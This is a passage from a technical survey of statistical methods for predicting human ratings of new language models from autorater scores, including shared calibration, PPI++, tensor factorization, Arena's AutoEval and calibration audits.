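Fiedler then recreated the developer's situation with the exam questions described earlier, from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Qwen 2.5 7B played the older model with existing labels, and Gemma 3 12B the new model without any. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, about 240 in biology and 430 in mathematics, and the rest formed the test set. For comparison, PPI++ used the same total number of labels but divided them between the two models. The table shows Gemma's score minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets:

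| Subject | Autorater | True gap | Raw gap | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
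| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
| Law | Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to 0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to 0.103) |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 (−0.177 to 0.011) | +0.010 (−0.076 to 0.096) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to 0.133) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 (−0.046 to 0.108) | +0.055 (−0.039 to 0.148) |

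The shared-calibration intervals missed the true gap in six of the eight comparisons, and the PPI++ intervals in one.

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but both autoraters gave Qwen the higher raw score, with intervals for the gap that excluded zero. Shared calibration made Qwen's false lead about two to three times as large, because it divides the raw gap by Qwen's J. With Mistral Large, the corrected gap is −0.127 / 0.38, or about −0.33. Dividing by a J between 0 and 1 enlarges the gap without changing its sign, so shared calibration can't correct the order when the raw scores rank two models wrongly.

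The cause was mainly a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low on both models, at 40% and 35%. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's rates gave 0.24 instead of 0.77. Even Qwen's own corrected score was 0.58 instead of 0.72. Its raw score on the test questions was about 5 points lower than the calibration questions implied, and dividing by 0.38 turned that into a 14-point error.

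In biology, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated a gap about three times too large. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no method is safe with such a poor autorater. The random choice of calibration questions probably also contributed to the error. PPI++ is unbiased for any autorater, and the estimates from both autoraters, which used the same calibration questions, were too high by a similar amount.

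Mathematics is a more worrying case because shared calibration gave Qwen a clear lead even though the autoraters were reasonably good and the two models were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the autorater, Gemma's corrected score was 7.3 points too low. Fiedler calculates that the difference in error rates between the models explains 5.4 of those points.

The interval was too narrow to include a tie because of how the variance of a corrected gap behaves. With N test questions, it is approximately

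V/(N·J²) + (Δp)²·[q0(1 − q0)/m0 + q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J⁴.

Here Δp is the raw gap, m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good calibration outputs, and V is the variance of the difference between the autorater's verdicts on the two models' answers to the same question. Using the same questions for both models makes V smaller, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. The second term covers uncertainty about the autorater, but it is multiplied by (Δp)², so it is almost zero when the raw scores are close. The interval then reflects almost only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Neither term accounts for error rates that differ between the models, and when the scores are close, even a small difference in error rates can make one model falsely appear better.

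### J and ΔJ as diagnostics

Fiedler recommends checking two numbers before trusting a corrected comparison. J indicates whether the autorater separates good outputs from bad ones well enough for a stable correction, and ΔJ is the difference in J between the two models. If the interval for ΔJ is far from zero, the developer shouldn't share calibration between the models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, and Fiedler describes the diagnostics as warning signals rather than acceptance criteria.

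The next table shows diagnostics for the six comparisons where shared calibration missed the true gap. All differences are Gemma minus Qwen, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Subject and autorater | ΔJ | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in specificity | Error in the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.29* | −0.24* | −0.05 | −0.38 |
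| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.35* | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.12 | −0.06* | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16* | +0.20 |

ΔJ gave a clear warning only in biology, partly because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, which can offset each other. In engineering, Mistral Large was more lenient toward Gemma, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. These changes pushed Gemma's score in the same direction but partly canceled in ΔJ. In the running example, if an autorater's sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.65, ΔJ is zero but the bias is 8 points. Checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have flagged four of the six comparisons instead of two.

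The other reason is lack of precision. In mathematics with Gemma 4, the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.14 to 0.08, and neither error rate differed significantly between the models. Yet a 4-point difference in sensitivity produced most of the false lead. Several hundred calibration questions were too few to detect a difference that mattered when the models were nearly tied.

Measuring ΔJ requires human labels on both models, because calculating the autorater's error rates on the new model requires knowing which of its outputs are good and which are bad. The new model's raw score can't replace those labels, because a raw score of 0.65, for example, could come from a true score of 0.50 with a specificity of 0.6 or from a true score of 0.58 with a specificity of 0.7.

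This removes much of the saving in labels. To measure the new model's specificity to within 10 points, the developer needs about 90 of its bad outputs, which means labeling about 185 random outputs if half are bad. With the same 185 labels, PPI++ would estimate the true score directly to within about 0.06, without assuming anything about the older models. Fiedler acknowledges this drawback and suggests that once an autorater's error rates have proved stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share calibration, but a newly released model is not yet in that set.

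Fiedler also asks developers to report whether their calibration labels come from the evaluated model or from other models, and to give q1, q0, J and ΔJ with intervals. If the diagnostics look bad, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favorable result.

### The Singapore study

Jain and colleagues got much better results from older models' labels. According to AICET's summary of the project, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the aim was to precisely estimate any new model's quality. Their study used programming feedback from 14 models, each of which also rated the feedback from all 14. People had labeled the feedback from six of the models.

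The method assumes that each autorater has the same sensitivity and specificity on every evaluated model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. The usual formula for the raw score then gives the expected pass rate for each model-autorater pair.

A regression uses 196 observed pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns (14 true scores and 28 error rates) by minimizing the sum of two losses. The prediction loss is small when the expected pass rates match the observed ones. The calibration loss penalizes departures from the true scores and error rates estimated from human labels, with a weight of 10 on specificity, 2 on true scores and 1 on sensitivity.

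The second loss is essential even though there are far more observations than unknowns. Each pass rate is a straight-line function of the true score, so shifting or stretching all the true scores together and adjusting the error rates to match gives exactly the same pass rates. Human labels fix the scale and therefore the error rates. A new model then adds 14 pass rates and only one unknown, its true score. The regression works roughly like a weighted average of 14 Rogan-Gladen estimates, with more weight on autoraters with a higher J.

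Jain and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels of some of the six models and predicting their true scores. They compared it with single autoraters and with votes among all 14:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single autorater | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing malformed verdicts | 4.8 |
| Rejection if at least four autoraters reject, after repair | 2.8 |
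| Regression with no labeled models | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labeled models | 1.2 |

With human labels for one model, the regression already matched the best voting rule. Choosing that rule's threshold of four also required human labels. The regression was much less sensitive than majority voting to malformed verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total.

The 1.2-point figure is the average of six errors, one for each model predicted using labels from the other five, while the 15.8-point figure is the largest error among six models. Jain and colleagues chose the weights in the calibration loss by trying many combinations and keeping the best. If they judged the combinations by the errors on the held-out models, the 1.2-point figure is somewhat optimistic.

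The six models' true scores were also easy to guess. They were 86.5%, 92.8%, 92.8%, 93.1%, 93.5% and 95.4%, and predicting each one with the median of the other five, without any autorater, gives an average error of 1.8 points. The regression's real advantage was on GPT-4, the weakest model, which the median guess misses by 6.6 points. With four or more labeled models, the regression's largest error on the unrepaired data stayed below the best voting rule's 4.4 points, whichever models were held out. The autoraters' scores must therefore have reflected GPT-4's lower quality.

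An average error of 1.2 points is about what a team would get from 200 to 300 human labels on randomly chosen outputs from the new model, which would take roughly 10 person-hours at the study's rate of annotation. The regression needed about 5,000 labels on the five older models to reach that accuracy. It is worth using if a team already has those labels or expects to evaluate many more models, but not if the team would have to collect them for a single comparison.

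The result is still surprisingly good for such weak autoraters. With a J of 0.21, which is typical for this task, a 2-point drop in one autorater's sensitivity would lower the corrected score of a model at 93% by about 9 points. Either sensitivities were almost the same on the held-out models, or the changes differed between autoraters and averaged out. Fiedler's comparisons could not benefit from this averaging because each relied on one autorater and one older model.

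Averaging doesn't help if all the autoraters miss the same mistakes in a new model's output. All 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback in this study, so a new model that produced more of the kind they miss would get inflated scores from every one of them. Jain and colleagues note that an autorater's ability to detect a mistake may depend on the type of mistake or on the model that made it, and they leave other tasks to future work.

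With an error of 1.2 points, the regression can tell GPT-4 from Claude Opus 3, which are 9 points apart, but it could not reliably rank the other four models, which lie within 0.7 points of each other.

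## Predicting a new model's human ratings from its autorater scores

Shared calibration fails when the autorater makes more mistakes on the new model's outputs than on older models' outputs. Human ratings of the older models can also show which qualities of an output affect how people and autoraters score it. An estimate that uses these qualities allows the autorater to err more on one model than on another, provided the qualities that cause its errors also appeared in the older models' outputs. This is a weaker assumption than assuming that the autorater's errors are constant across models.

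Maia Polo and colleagues use a statistical model of the evaluated models, prompts and raters. The website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) trains an autorater on millions of human votes. Neither method needs human labels for the new model. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that predicts a model's scores on skipped prompts from other models' scores, but it needs some scores for the model itself.

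### A low-rank model of models, prompts and raters

Maia Polo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the university MBZUAI, assume that a small number of skills explains most ratings. Each evaluated model has a level s of each skill, each prompt demands each skill to some degree d, and each rater gives each skill a weight w. People count as one rater, and each autorater counts as another. The quality of model m's output on prompt p, as rater r perceives it, is

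Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ s(m, l)·d(p, l)·w(r, l),

where the sum runs over the skills l.

The values of Ψ form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, of models, prompts and raters. Writing the table as a sum of products is called tensor factorization, and it is low-rank if the number of skills is small. With 4 models, 1,000 prompts and 9 raters, the table has 36,000 entries, but a factorization with 10 skills uses only 10,130 numbers. Maia Polo and colleagues use 10 skills in all their experiments. The skills have no names or set meanings, because they are chosen only to explain the ratings as well as possible.

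An ordered-logit model turns Ψ into the probability of each possible rating. It uses the same formula as the regression of Dubois and colleagues, with Ψ in place of φ, but gives each rater its own cutpoints because raters use the same scale differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of two autoraters with a 5-point scale, where one uses all five scores and the other only the top three. The cutpoints also account for a rater's general strictness. For side-by-side comparisons, the formula uses the difference between the two models' Ψ values, and the cutpoints account for any preference for the answer in a particular position.

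### Fitting the model and adding a new one

The fit has two stages:

1. Using only autorater scores, estimate the models' skill levels, the prompts' demands, and the autoraters' weights and cutpoints.
2. Freeze all of these, and use the human labels to estimate people's weights and cutpoints.

The second stage can work with few human labels because, for ratings on a 5-point scale, it estimates only 10 weights and 4 cutpoints, however many models and prompts there are. An optional third stage adjusts everything to fit the human labels. It can improve predictions when each prompt has several human labels, but it makes the method's confidence intervals invalid.

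To add a new model, the developer collects autorater scores for its outputs and finds the skill levels that best explain them, keeping everything else fixed. The developer then combines these levels with the human raters' weights to get the probability of each human rating on each prompt, and averages over the prompts to get the predicted human score.

Suppose there are only two skills, accuracy and polish, and all ratings are pass or fail with cutpoints at zero. Half the prompts are factual questions, which require 2 units of accuracy and 1 of polish. The other half ask for emails, which require 1 unit of accuracy and 2 of polish. In the first stage, the developer finds that an autorater gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and polish a weight of 1. In the second stage, the developer finds from human labels on older models that people give accuracy a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.5.

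The autorater passes 73% of the new model's answers to factual questions and 94% of its emails. These rates correspond to Ψ values of 1 and 2.75, because the pass rate here is 1/(1 + exp(−Ψ)). If x is the model's accuracy and y its polish, then

- for questions, 2·0.5·x + 1·1·y = x + y = 1;
- for emails, 1·0.5·x + 2·1·y = 0.5x + 2y = 2.75.

The solution is x = −0.5 and y = 1.5, so the model is polished but inaccurate. With people's weights, Ψ is 2·1·(−0.5) + 1·0.5·1.5 = −0.25 for questions and 1·1·(−0.5) + 2·0.5·1.5 = 1 for emails. We therefore expect people to accept 44% of its answers and 73% of its emails.

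The table compares it with a second model that is accurate but plain:

| | Polished model | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, polish | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Autorater passes, questions | 73% | 73% |
| Autorater passes, emails | 94% | 44% |
| Raw score | 84% | 58% |
| Predicted human passes, questions | 44% | 94% |
| Predicted human passes, emails | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted human score | 58% | 84% |

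The raw scores rank the two models in the wrong order, and shared calibration would not change that order. The factorization corrects it because the autorater's score variation across prompts separates polish from accuracy.

The prediction works only for qualities that appear in the older models' data. Suppose the new model gets high scores from the autorater by citing sources that don't exist, which no older model did. The autorater's scores could be the same as before, in which case the fitted skill levels and the predicted human score of 58% would be too. People who checked the sources would rate the model lower, but this couldn't be detected from the autorater's scores.

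### When the scores determine the skills

Scores from a single autorater can't separate accuracy from polish. Replacing these skills with suitable mixtures of the two would explain the scores equally well but could change the predicted human ratings. A second autorater that weighs the skills differently rules out most of these mixtures.

Maia Polo and colleagues give conditions under which the cutpoints, the table of Ψ values and the skills are all identifiable:

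- Every combination of model, prompt and rater has some chance of appearing in the data, with both orders of each pair for side-by-side comparisons.
- The scales have a fixed zero point. For single-output ratings, the lowest cutpoint is zero. For side-by-side ratings, one model serves as the reference.
- The models, prompts and raters are varied enough, by a condition that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s.
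- Fixed conventions settle the units and the order of the skills.

Kruskal's condition applies to three tables, which list the models' skill levels, the prompts' demands and the raters' weights. Each table has one column per skill and one row per model, prompt or rater. A table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that no column in any set of k columns is a weighted sum of the others. With L skills, the three ranks must add up to at least 2L + 2. With two skills, the total must be at least 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so each table must have a rank of 2. Each table therefore needs at least two rows that are not multiples of each other, which takes at least two models, two kinds of prompt and two raters.

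For ten skills, the theorem's condition requires the ranks of the three tables to total at least 22. A table's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns. Gecko, a benchmark, has four models and eight autoraters, so holding out one model limits the total to 3 + 10 + 8 = 21 in the stage that uses only autorater scores. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the skills are identifiable, though they may still be, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

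The theorem also does not cover a new model, because nobody has rated its outputs and so the first condition fails. Its predicted human score depends on the assumption that people weigh the skills the same way for every model. The older models must also have varied in each skill that people care about. For example, if all the older models were equally polished, human votes in a side-by-side evaluation would not show how much people value polish.

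### Tests on held-out models

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method by removing all human labels for one model, predicting its human scores, and repeating this for each model. They used three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Models | Human labels | Autoraters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | Images from text | 4 | about 18,000 comparisons | 8 |
| BigGen Bench | Text, rated on a 5-point scale | 4 | 2,780 ratings | 15 |
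| LMArena | Chatbot answers | 10 | nearly 5,000 comparisons | 24 |

The predictions closely tracked the human results on all three. On Gecko and LMArena, the method usually predicted which of two models people would prefer. Maia Polo and colleagues plot these results but don't report an average error or compare the predictions with those of a simpler correction.

Four models are too few to show how reliable the method is for a fifth. A random guess puts four models in the right order one time in 24. With four data points, even a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and human scores would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Gecko provides more data points because each model has a predicted result against each of the other three, but these cover only six pairs of models.

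LMArena is a better test because it has ten models and 45 pairs, but its human results are less precise because each pair has only about 106 votes on average. The difference between two models' win rates has a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points, so the data can't show whether a prediction is accurate to within a few points.

A developer with a new model has only older models to learn from, but when the method predicted the scores of an older held-out model, it could also learn from newer and stronger ones.

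### How often the intervals contain the true value

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their confidence intervals only in simulations. They generated ratings from their own statistical model, with 10 evaluated models and 20 autoraters, and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true value of Ψ for people on a given prompt.

The standard intervals treat the skills and demands from the first stage as exact. With 100 prompts and 100 human labels, coverage was 0.97. In the hardest setting, with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the number of autorater scores. More human labels lowered coverage because they narrowed the intervals without correcting errors from the first stage.

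A bootstrap that repeats both stages on simulated ratings raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.99 in all settings and made the intervals 15% to 24% wider. But with 500 prompts and 500 human labels, even the bootstrap intervals were all correct at once in only 64% of simulations.

None of these simulations held out a model. The human labels came from randomly chosen combinations of model and prompt, so every model could have some. The simulations also assume that the low-rank model is correct. So they don't show how often an interval would contain the human score of a real model that people had never rated.

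The four-model benchmarks could not have settled this either. Even if the intervals had contained the human score for all four models, the true coverage could have been as low as 47%, because four successes out of four would still occur about one time in 20 at that coverage. With ten successes out of ten, the true coverage could have been as low as 74% by the same criterion.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, did test intervals on held-out models. Their method, ANCHOR, uses only side-by-side comparisons. It assumes that the log-odds of an autorater preferring model i's answer to model j's are

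c·(h_i − h_j) + bias,

where h_i and h_j are the models' human scores, c is the autorater's sensitivity to differences in human scores, and the bias depends on features of the two answers. The method learns c and the bias from older models and assumes that both stay the same for the new one.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on 20 Chatbot Arena models, treating each in turn as new. On average, it placed a model 0.55 ranks from its position by human votes. But its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. If the intervals truly had 95% coverage and the tests were independent, the chance of six or more misses would be less than one in a thousand. The human scores are also estimates, and the intervals don't include their uncertainty, so errors in those scores may explain some misses. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about intervals for models without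 human labels.

Collecting more autorater comparisons wouldn't necessarily improve the prediction. As in the regression of Jain and colleagues, only human labels can set the scale, because doubling every human score and halving every autorater's sensitivity would leave the autorater comparisons unchanged. In simulations with 1,000 human comparisons, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of autorater comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000. The uncertainty from the autorater data fell substantially, but the uncertainty from the human data hardly changed. However, two equal models stay equal on any scale, so more autorater comparisons can keep improving the estimate of whether a new model is better or worse than a close rival, provided the method's other assumptions hold.

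### Panels that share a bias

Autoraters often reward the same wrong qualities. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated panels of 20 autoraters whose weights on different skills all differed from people's by the same angle. At 0 degrees an autorater weighs the skills as people do, at 90 degrees its weights are unrelated to theirs, and at 180 degrees its weights are the opposite of theirs. The researchers also varied how much the autoraters differed from each other.

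When the autoraters were diverse, the predictions were as accurate as those from a panel with independent, random weights. This held at every angle, even when every autorater's preferences were the opposite of people's. An autorater that reliably gives accurate answers low scores still provides information about accuracy, because the human labels make it possible to learn that its low scores indicate accurate answers.

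Errors increased only when the autoraters were nearly identical and their angle was between 45 and 135 degrees. In the worst case, at 90 degrees with 400 human labels, the error was about twice that of the panel with random weights. Nearly identical autoraters provide too little information to separate the skills, and human labels can't fully make up for this because they only help estimate people's weights on the skills that the first stage found.

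It is hard to tell how diverse a real panel is in this sense. The 24 autoraters for LMArena are all Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 12 personas, such as a fact-checker, a copy editor and a beginner, each using two ways of scoring. Different instructions may lead to different weights, but all the personas share the model's blind spots. Maia Polo and colleagues report the same conclusions for BigGen Bench, where the panel included several model families.

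### Arena's AutoEval

Arena added AutoEval scores to its leaderboards on 30 July 2026 so that a new model can have a score before many people have voted on it. The autorater is a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Arena trained it on millions of votes so that answers people prefer tend to get higher numbers. According to Arena, its reward model for text predicts human votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

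AutoEval scores a new model in four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts and answers from its live comparisons.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one of the two original answers.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. If the new model's answer scores 0.4 higher, for example, it gets 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.6 of a vote.
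4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

Arena tested this with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026, using models released after that date. The rank correlation between AutoEval scores and scores from human votes was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell within the confidence intervals of the human-vote scores. Arena also checked which of two models AutoEval rated higher, using more than 40 models:

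| Gap in scores from human votes | AutoEval's accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% |
| More than 10 points | over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | human votes can't separate the models |

This is strong evidence that AutoEval can rank new models, because the tested models came after the training data, as a developer's new model would. The correlation was high even though Arena had since begun counting votes from comparisons held within ordinary chat sessions, where prompts tend to be longer and harder (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 12 May).

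Arena's scores follow the Elo scale, on which a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of comparisons. That makes over 90% accuracy on gaps above 10 points impressive, although the figure includes many pairs that are much further apart and easier to order. If AutoEval made no mistakes on gaps above 15 points, all its mistakes in this group were on gaps of 10 to 15 points, so its accuracy there must have been lower than the overall figure.

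The confidence intervals are also a lenient test of a score's size. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the margin of error is roughly ±20 points, so an AutoEval score could be 15 points off and still fall within the interval.

Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough human votes arrive. The scores are short-term forecasts, and Arena can check their accuracy against the votes. It can also use the votes to retrain the reward model, which it considers necessary because people's preferences and the models keep changing. A company that copied the method without continuing to collect human votes would lose both this accuracy check and the new training data.

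Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick promising models from a large pool before testing them with human votes. This is sensible, but selection will inflate the chosen models' AutoEval scores, as with any autorater.

### What a high rank correlation shows

Both methods' results rely partly on the correlation between predicted and human scores. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models. In the running example, the raw scores put the models in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though most of the scores are wrong.

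It also says little about the order of close rivals when the models vary widely in quality. The most common measure, Spearman's correlation, is

1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and true ranks. The table shows what happens to a perfect ranking of 40 models after various mistakes:

| Mistake | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
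| Every score 10 points too high | 1.000 |
| The top four models in reverse order | 0.998 |
| 1st and 2nd swapped, 3rd and 4th swapped, and so on to the end | 0.996 |
| One model ranked ten places too high | 0.990 |
| Every group of four neighbors in reverse order | 0.981 |

In the last row, the ranking gets every comparison within a group of four wrong, but the correlation is still above 0.98. The fourth row is the most relevant to a developer with one new model, because the prediction for that model can be badly wrong while the correlation across all 40 remains at 0.99. Arena's accuracy figures for different gaps rule out some of these mistakes, so they are more informative than its correlation.

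*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured how much easy comparisons contribute to a metric's correlation with human judgments. It studied older automatic metrics, which score a summary by its similarity to a human-written one. For one of these metrics, BERTScore, the correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.77 across all pairs of 16 summarization systems, but 0.42 among the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

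Recent papers had reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE, the most popular metric. Among systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was 0.08 on one dataset and zero on another. The differences that researchers usually reported were therefore almost useless for predicting which system people would rate higher. These correlations are imprecise because they come from few pairs and noisy human judgments, but the drop is large.

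Language models used as autoraters can have the same problem. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo checked the factual accuracy of text from several systems and ranked 26% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order, on average across eight datasets. Most of the systems were too similar for the human labels to separate, so some of these apparent mistakes may come from noise in the labels. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that this noise keeps even a perfect metric from reaching a correlation of 1. It also notes that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks.

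With few models, even a fairly high correlation can be due to chance. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and autorater scores for five models and found a rank correlation of 0.60. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would occur 28% of the time. The scores also differed by an average of 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the autorater's score would have been a poor estimate of a model's human rating.

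A bias that autoraters share can put a new model at the wrong rank while barely changing the order of the others. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, autoraters preferred longer answers, but the statistical model had no information about length. The estimated scores stayed in nearly the right order, but the new model's rank was systematically wrong. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting correlations separately for pairs with small and large gaps. For claims about a model's score, developers also need to know the typical error on held-out models. ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182 in log-odds, or about 32 points on Arena's scale, which is enough to make an even match look like a 54.5% win rate.

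## Testing whether a calibration still holds for the new model

A calibration that was accurate for every older model can still be wrong for a new one. To check, the developer can have people label a sample of the new model's outputs, called an audit sample, and compare those labels with the calibrated scores.

### The zero-mean-error condition

Landesberg and Narayan treat a calibration as a function f that turns an autorater score into a predicted human label. It can also use other features of the output, such as its length. To estimate the new model's true score, the developer averages f over the model's outputs. If y is the label people would give an output, the bias of this estimate is

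E[f] − θ = E[f] − E[y] = E[f − y],

where E stands for the average over all the new model's outputs. The calibrated score is therefore unbiased exactly when the calibration's average error on that model is zero. This follows from the definition of the true score as the average human label, and it needs no assumption about how the autorater works.

The condition covers most of the methods described so far, because each one assigns a value to a pass and a value to a rejection. In the table, the older model has a true score of 0.5, and the autorater's error rates on it are the usual ones. The last three columns give the average error on three possible new models:

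| Method | Value of a pass | Value of a rejection | θ = 0.5, same error rates | θ = 0.9, same error rates | θ = 0.5, specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Conditional calibration | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.17 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |

Whether a calibration holds depends on both the model and the calibration method. The average error of Rogan-Gladen is zero if the autorater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new model, but it can also be zero if they change, because the effects of the changes can cancel.

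The average error also includes any error from fitting f to a limited number of older labels. Landesberg and Narayan note that this part shrinks as the calibration set grows. With a small calibration set, a nonzero average error may therefore come from a poor fit rather than a change in the autorater's behavior.

### Prentice's stricter criterion

Medical researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements such as tumor growth that stand in for slow outcomes such as survival. The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989, according to *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011). One of his criteria, as summarized in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, is that the surrogate's effect on the true endpoint must not vary between treatment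 groups. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing their treatment should not change our prediction of the outcome.

For autoraters, Prentice's criterion requires that outputs with the same score be equally likely to be good, whichever model wrote them. In the running example, 75% of every model's passes and 12.5% of its rejections would have to be good. A model with a true score of 0.9 violates the criterion even if the autorater's error rates stay the same, because 96% of its passes and 56% of its rejections are good. On a pass-or-fail scale, an informative but imperfect autorater can satisfy both Prentice's criterion and constancy only when the models have the same true score.

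Prentice's criterion guarantees that a well-fitted conditional calibration has an average error of zero, both overall and among outputs with any given score. The zero-mean-error condition requires only the overall average to be zero, so more models can meet it, which is useful because Prentice's criterion is hard to satisfy. SPIRIT-Surrogate calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice, and Buyse suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

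Under the weaker condition, large errors can cancel. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions and half ask for emails, and a model's calibrated score is 0.50 on both. People accept 35% of its factual answers and 65% of its emails. The average error is zero, so the overall score of 0.50 is correct, but the score is 15 points too high for factual questions and 15 points too low for emails. The overall score would mislead a developer who chose this model for a factual help desk. It would also become wrong if the mix of prompts changed. With 80% factual questions, people would accept 41% of the responses, but the calibrated score would still be 0.50.

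Landesberg and Narayan suggest detecting such errors by testing subgroups separately, or by dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the average error in each. This takes many more labels. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, 200 labels spread over ten groups give each group's average error only to within about 0.18.

### Running an audit

Landesberg and Narayan's audit has three steps:

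1. Draw a random sample of the new model's outputs and have people label them. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per model.
2. Subtract each human label from the calibrated score, and use a t-test to check whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. The test should allow for uncertainty in the calibration itself, and it should use a stricter significance level when the developer audits several models.
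3. If the test finds no significant error, report the calibrated score. Otherwise, recalibrate with labels on the new model, or decline to report a level.

A developer who declines to report a level can still compare the models that passed. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend repeating the audit for new time periods and user groups, since the calibration may stop holding even if the model doesn't change.

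One warning sign, which requires no human labels, is that more than 5% of the new model's autorater scores fall outside the range of scores in the calibration set. The calibration must then extrapolate to those scores, and by default Landesberg and Narayan report only rankings and bounds. The check works only for numeric scores, and it misses a model whose bad outputs get scores within the calibration range.

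The simplest way to recalibrate is to subtract the average error found in the audit, which amounts to PPI with calibrated scores in place of raw ones. It makes sense to do this every time, because it makes the estimated average unbiased whether or not the test was significant. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to withhold the level by default because the adjustment fixes only the average, but the average is what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the calibrated score is 5 points too high and people label 100 outputs. The test will miss the error about 76% of the time, and the developer will then report a score 5 points too high with an interval that is too narrow. Subtracting the measured error gives an unbiased estimate with a valid margin of error of about 8 points.

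### The experiment on Arena prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on the benchmark of 4,961 prompts mentioned earlier. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, and five systems answered them:

- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction, which supplied the calibration labels;
- the same model and instruction with a different random seed;
- the same model with an instruction to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that helps the user most;
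- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- a system instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

The autorater was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5 supplied the labels used as ground truth. Both received the same instructions and scored answers from 0 to 100. Because the two models share the same company and instructions, they may also share biases that people don't have, which could have made calibration easier than it would be with human labels.

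The next table shows how often 95% intervals contained the reference score, leaving out the misleading system:

| Type of interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Around raw scores | 0% |
| Around calibrated scores, treating the calibration as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Around calibrated scores, allowing for uncertainty in the calibration | 70% to 89% |
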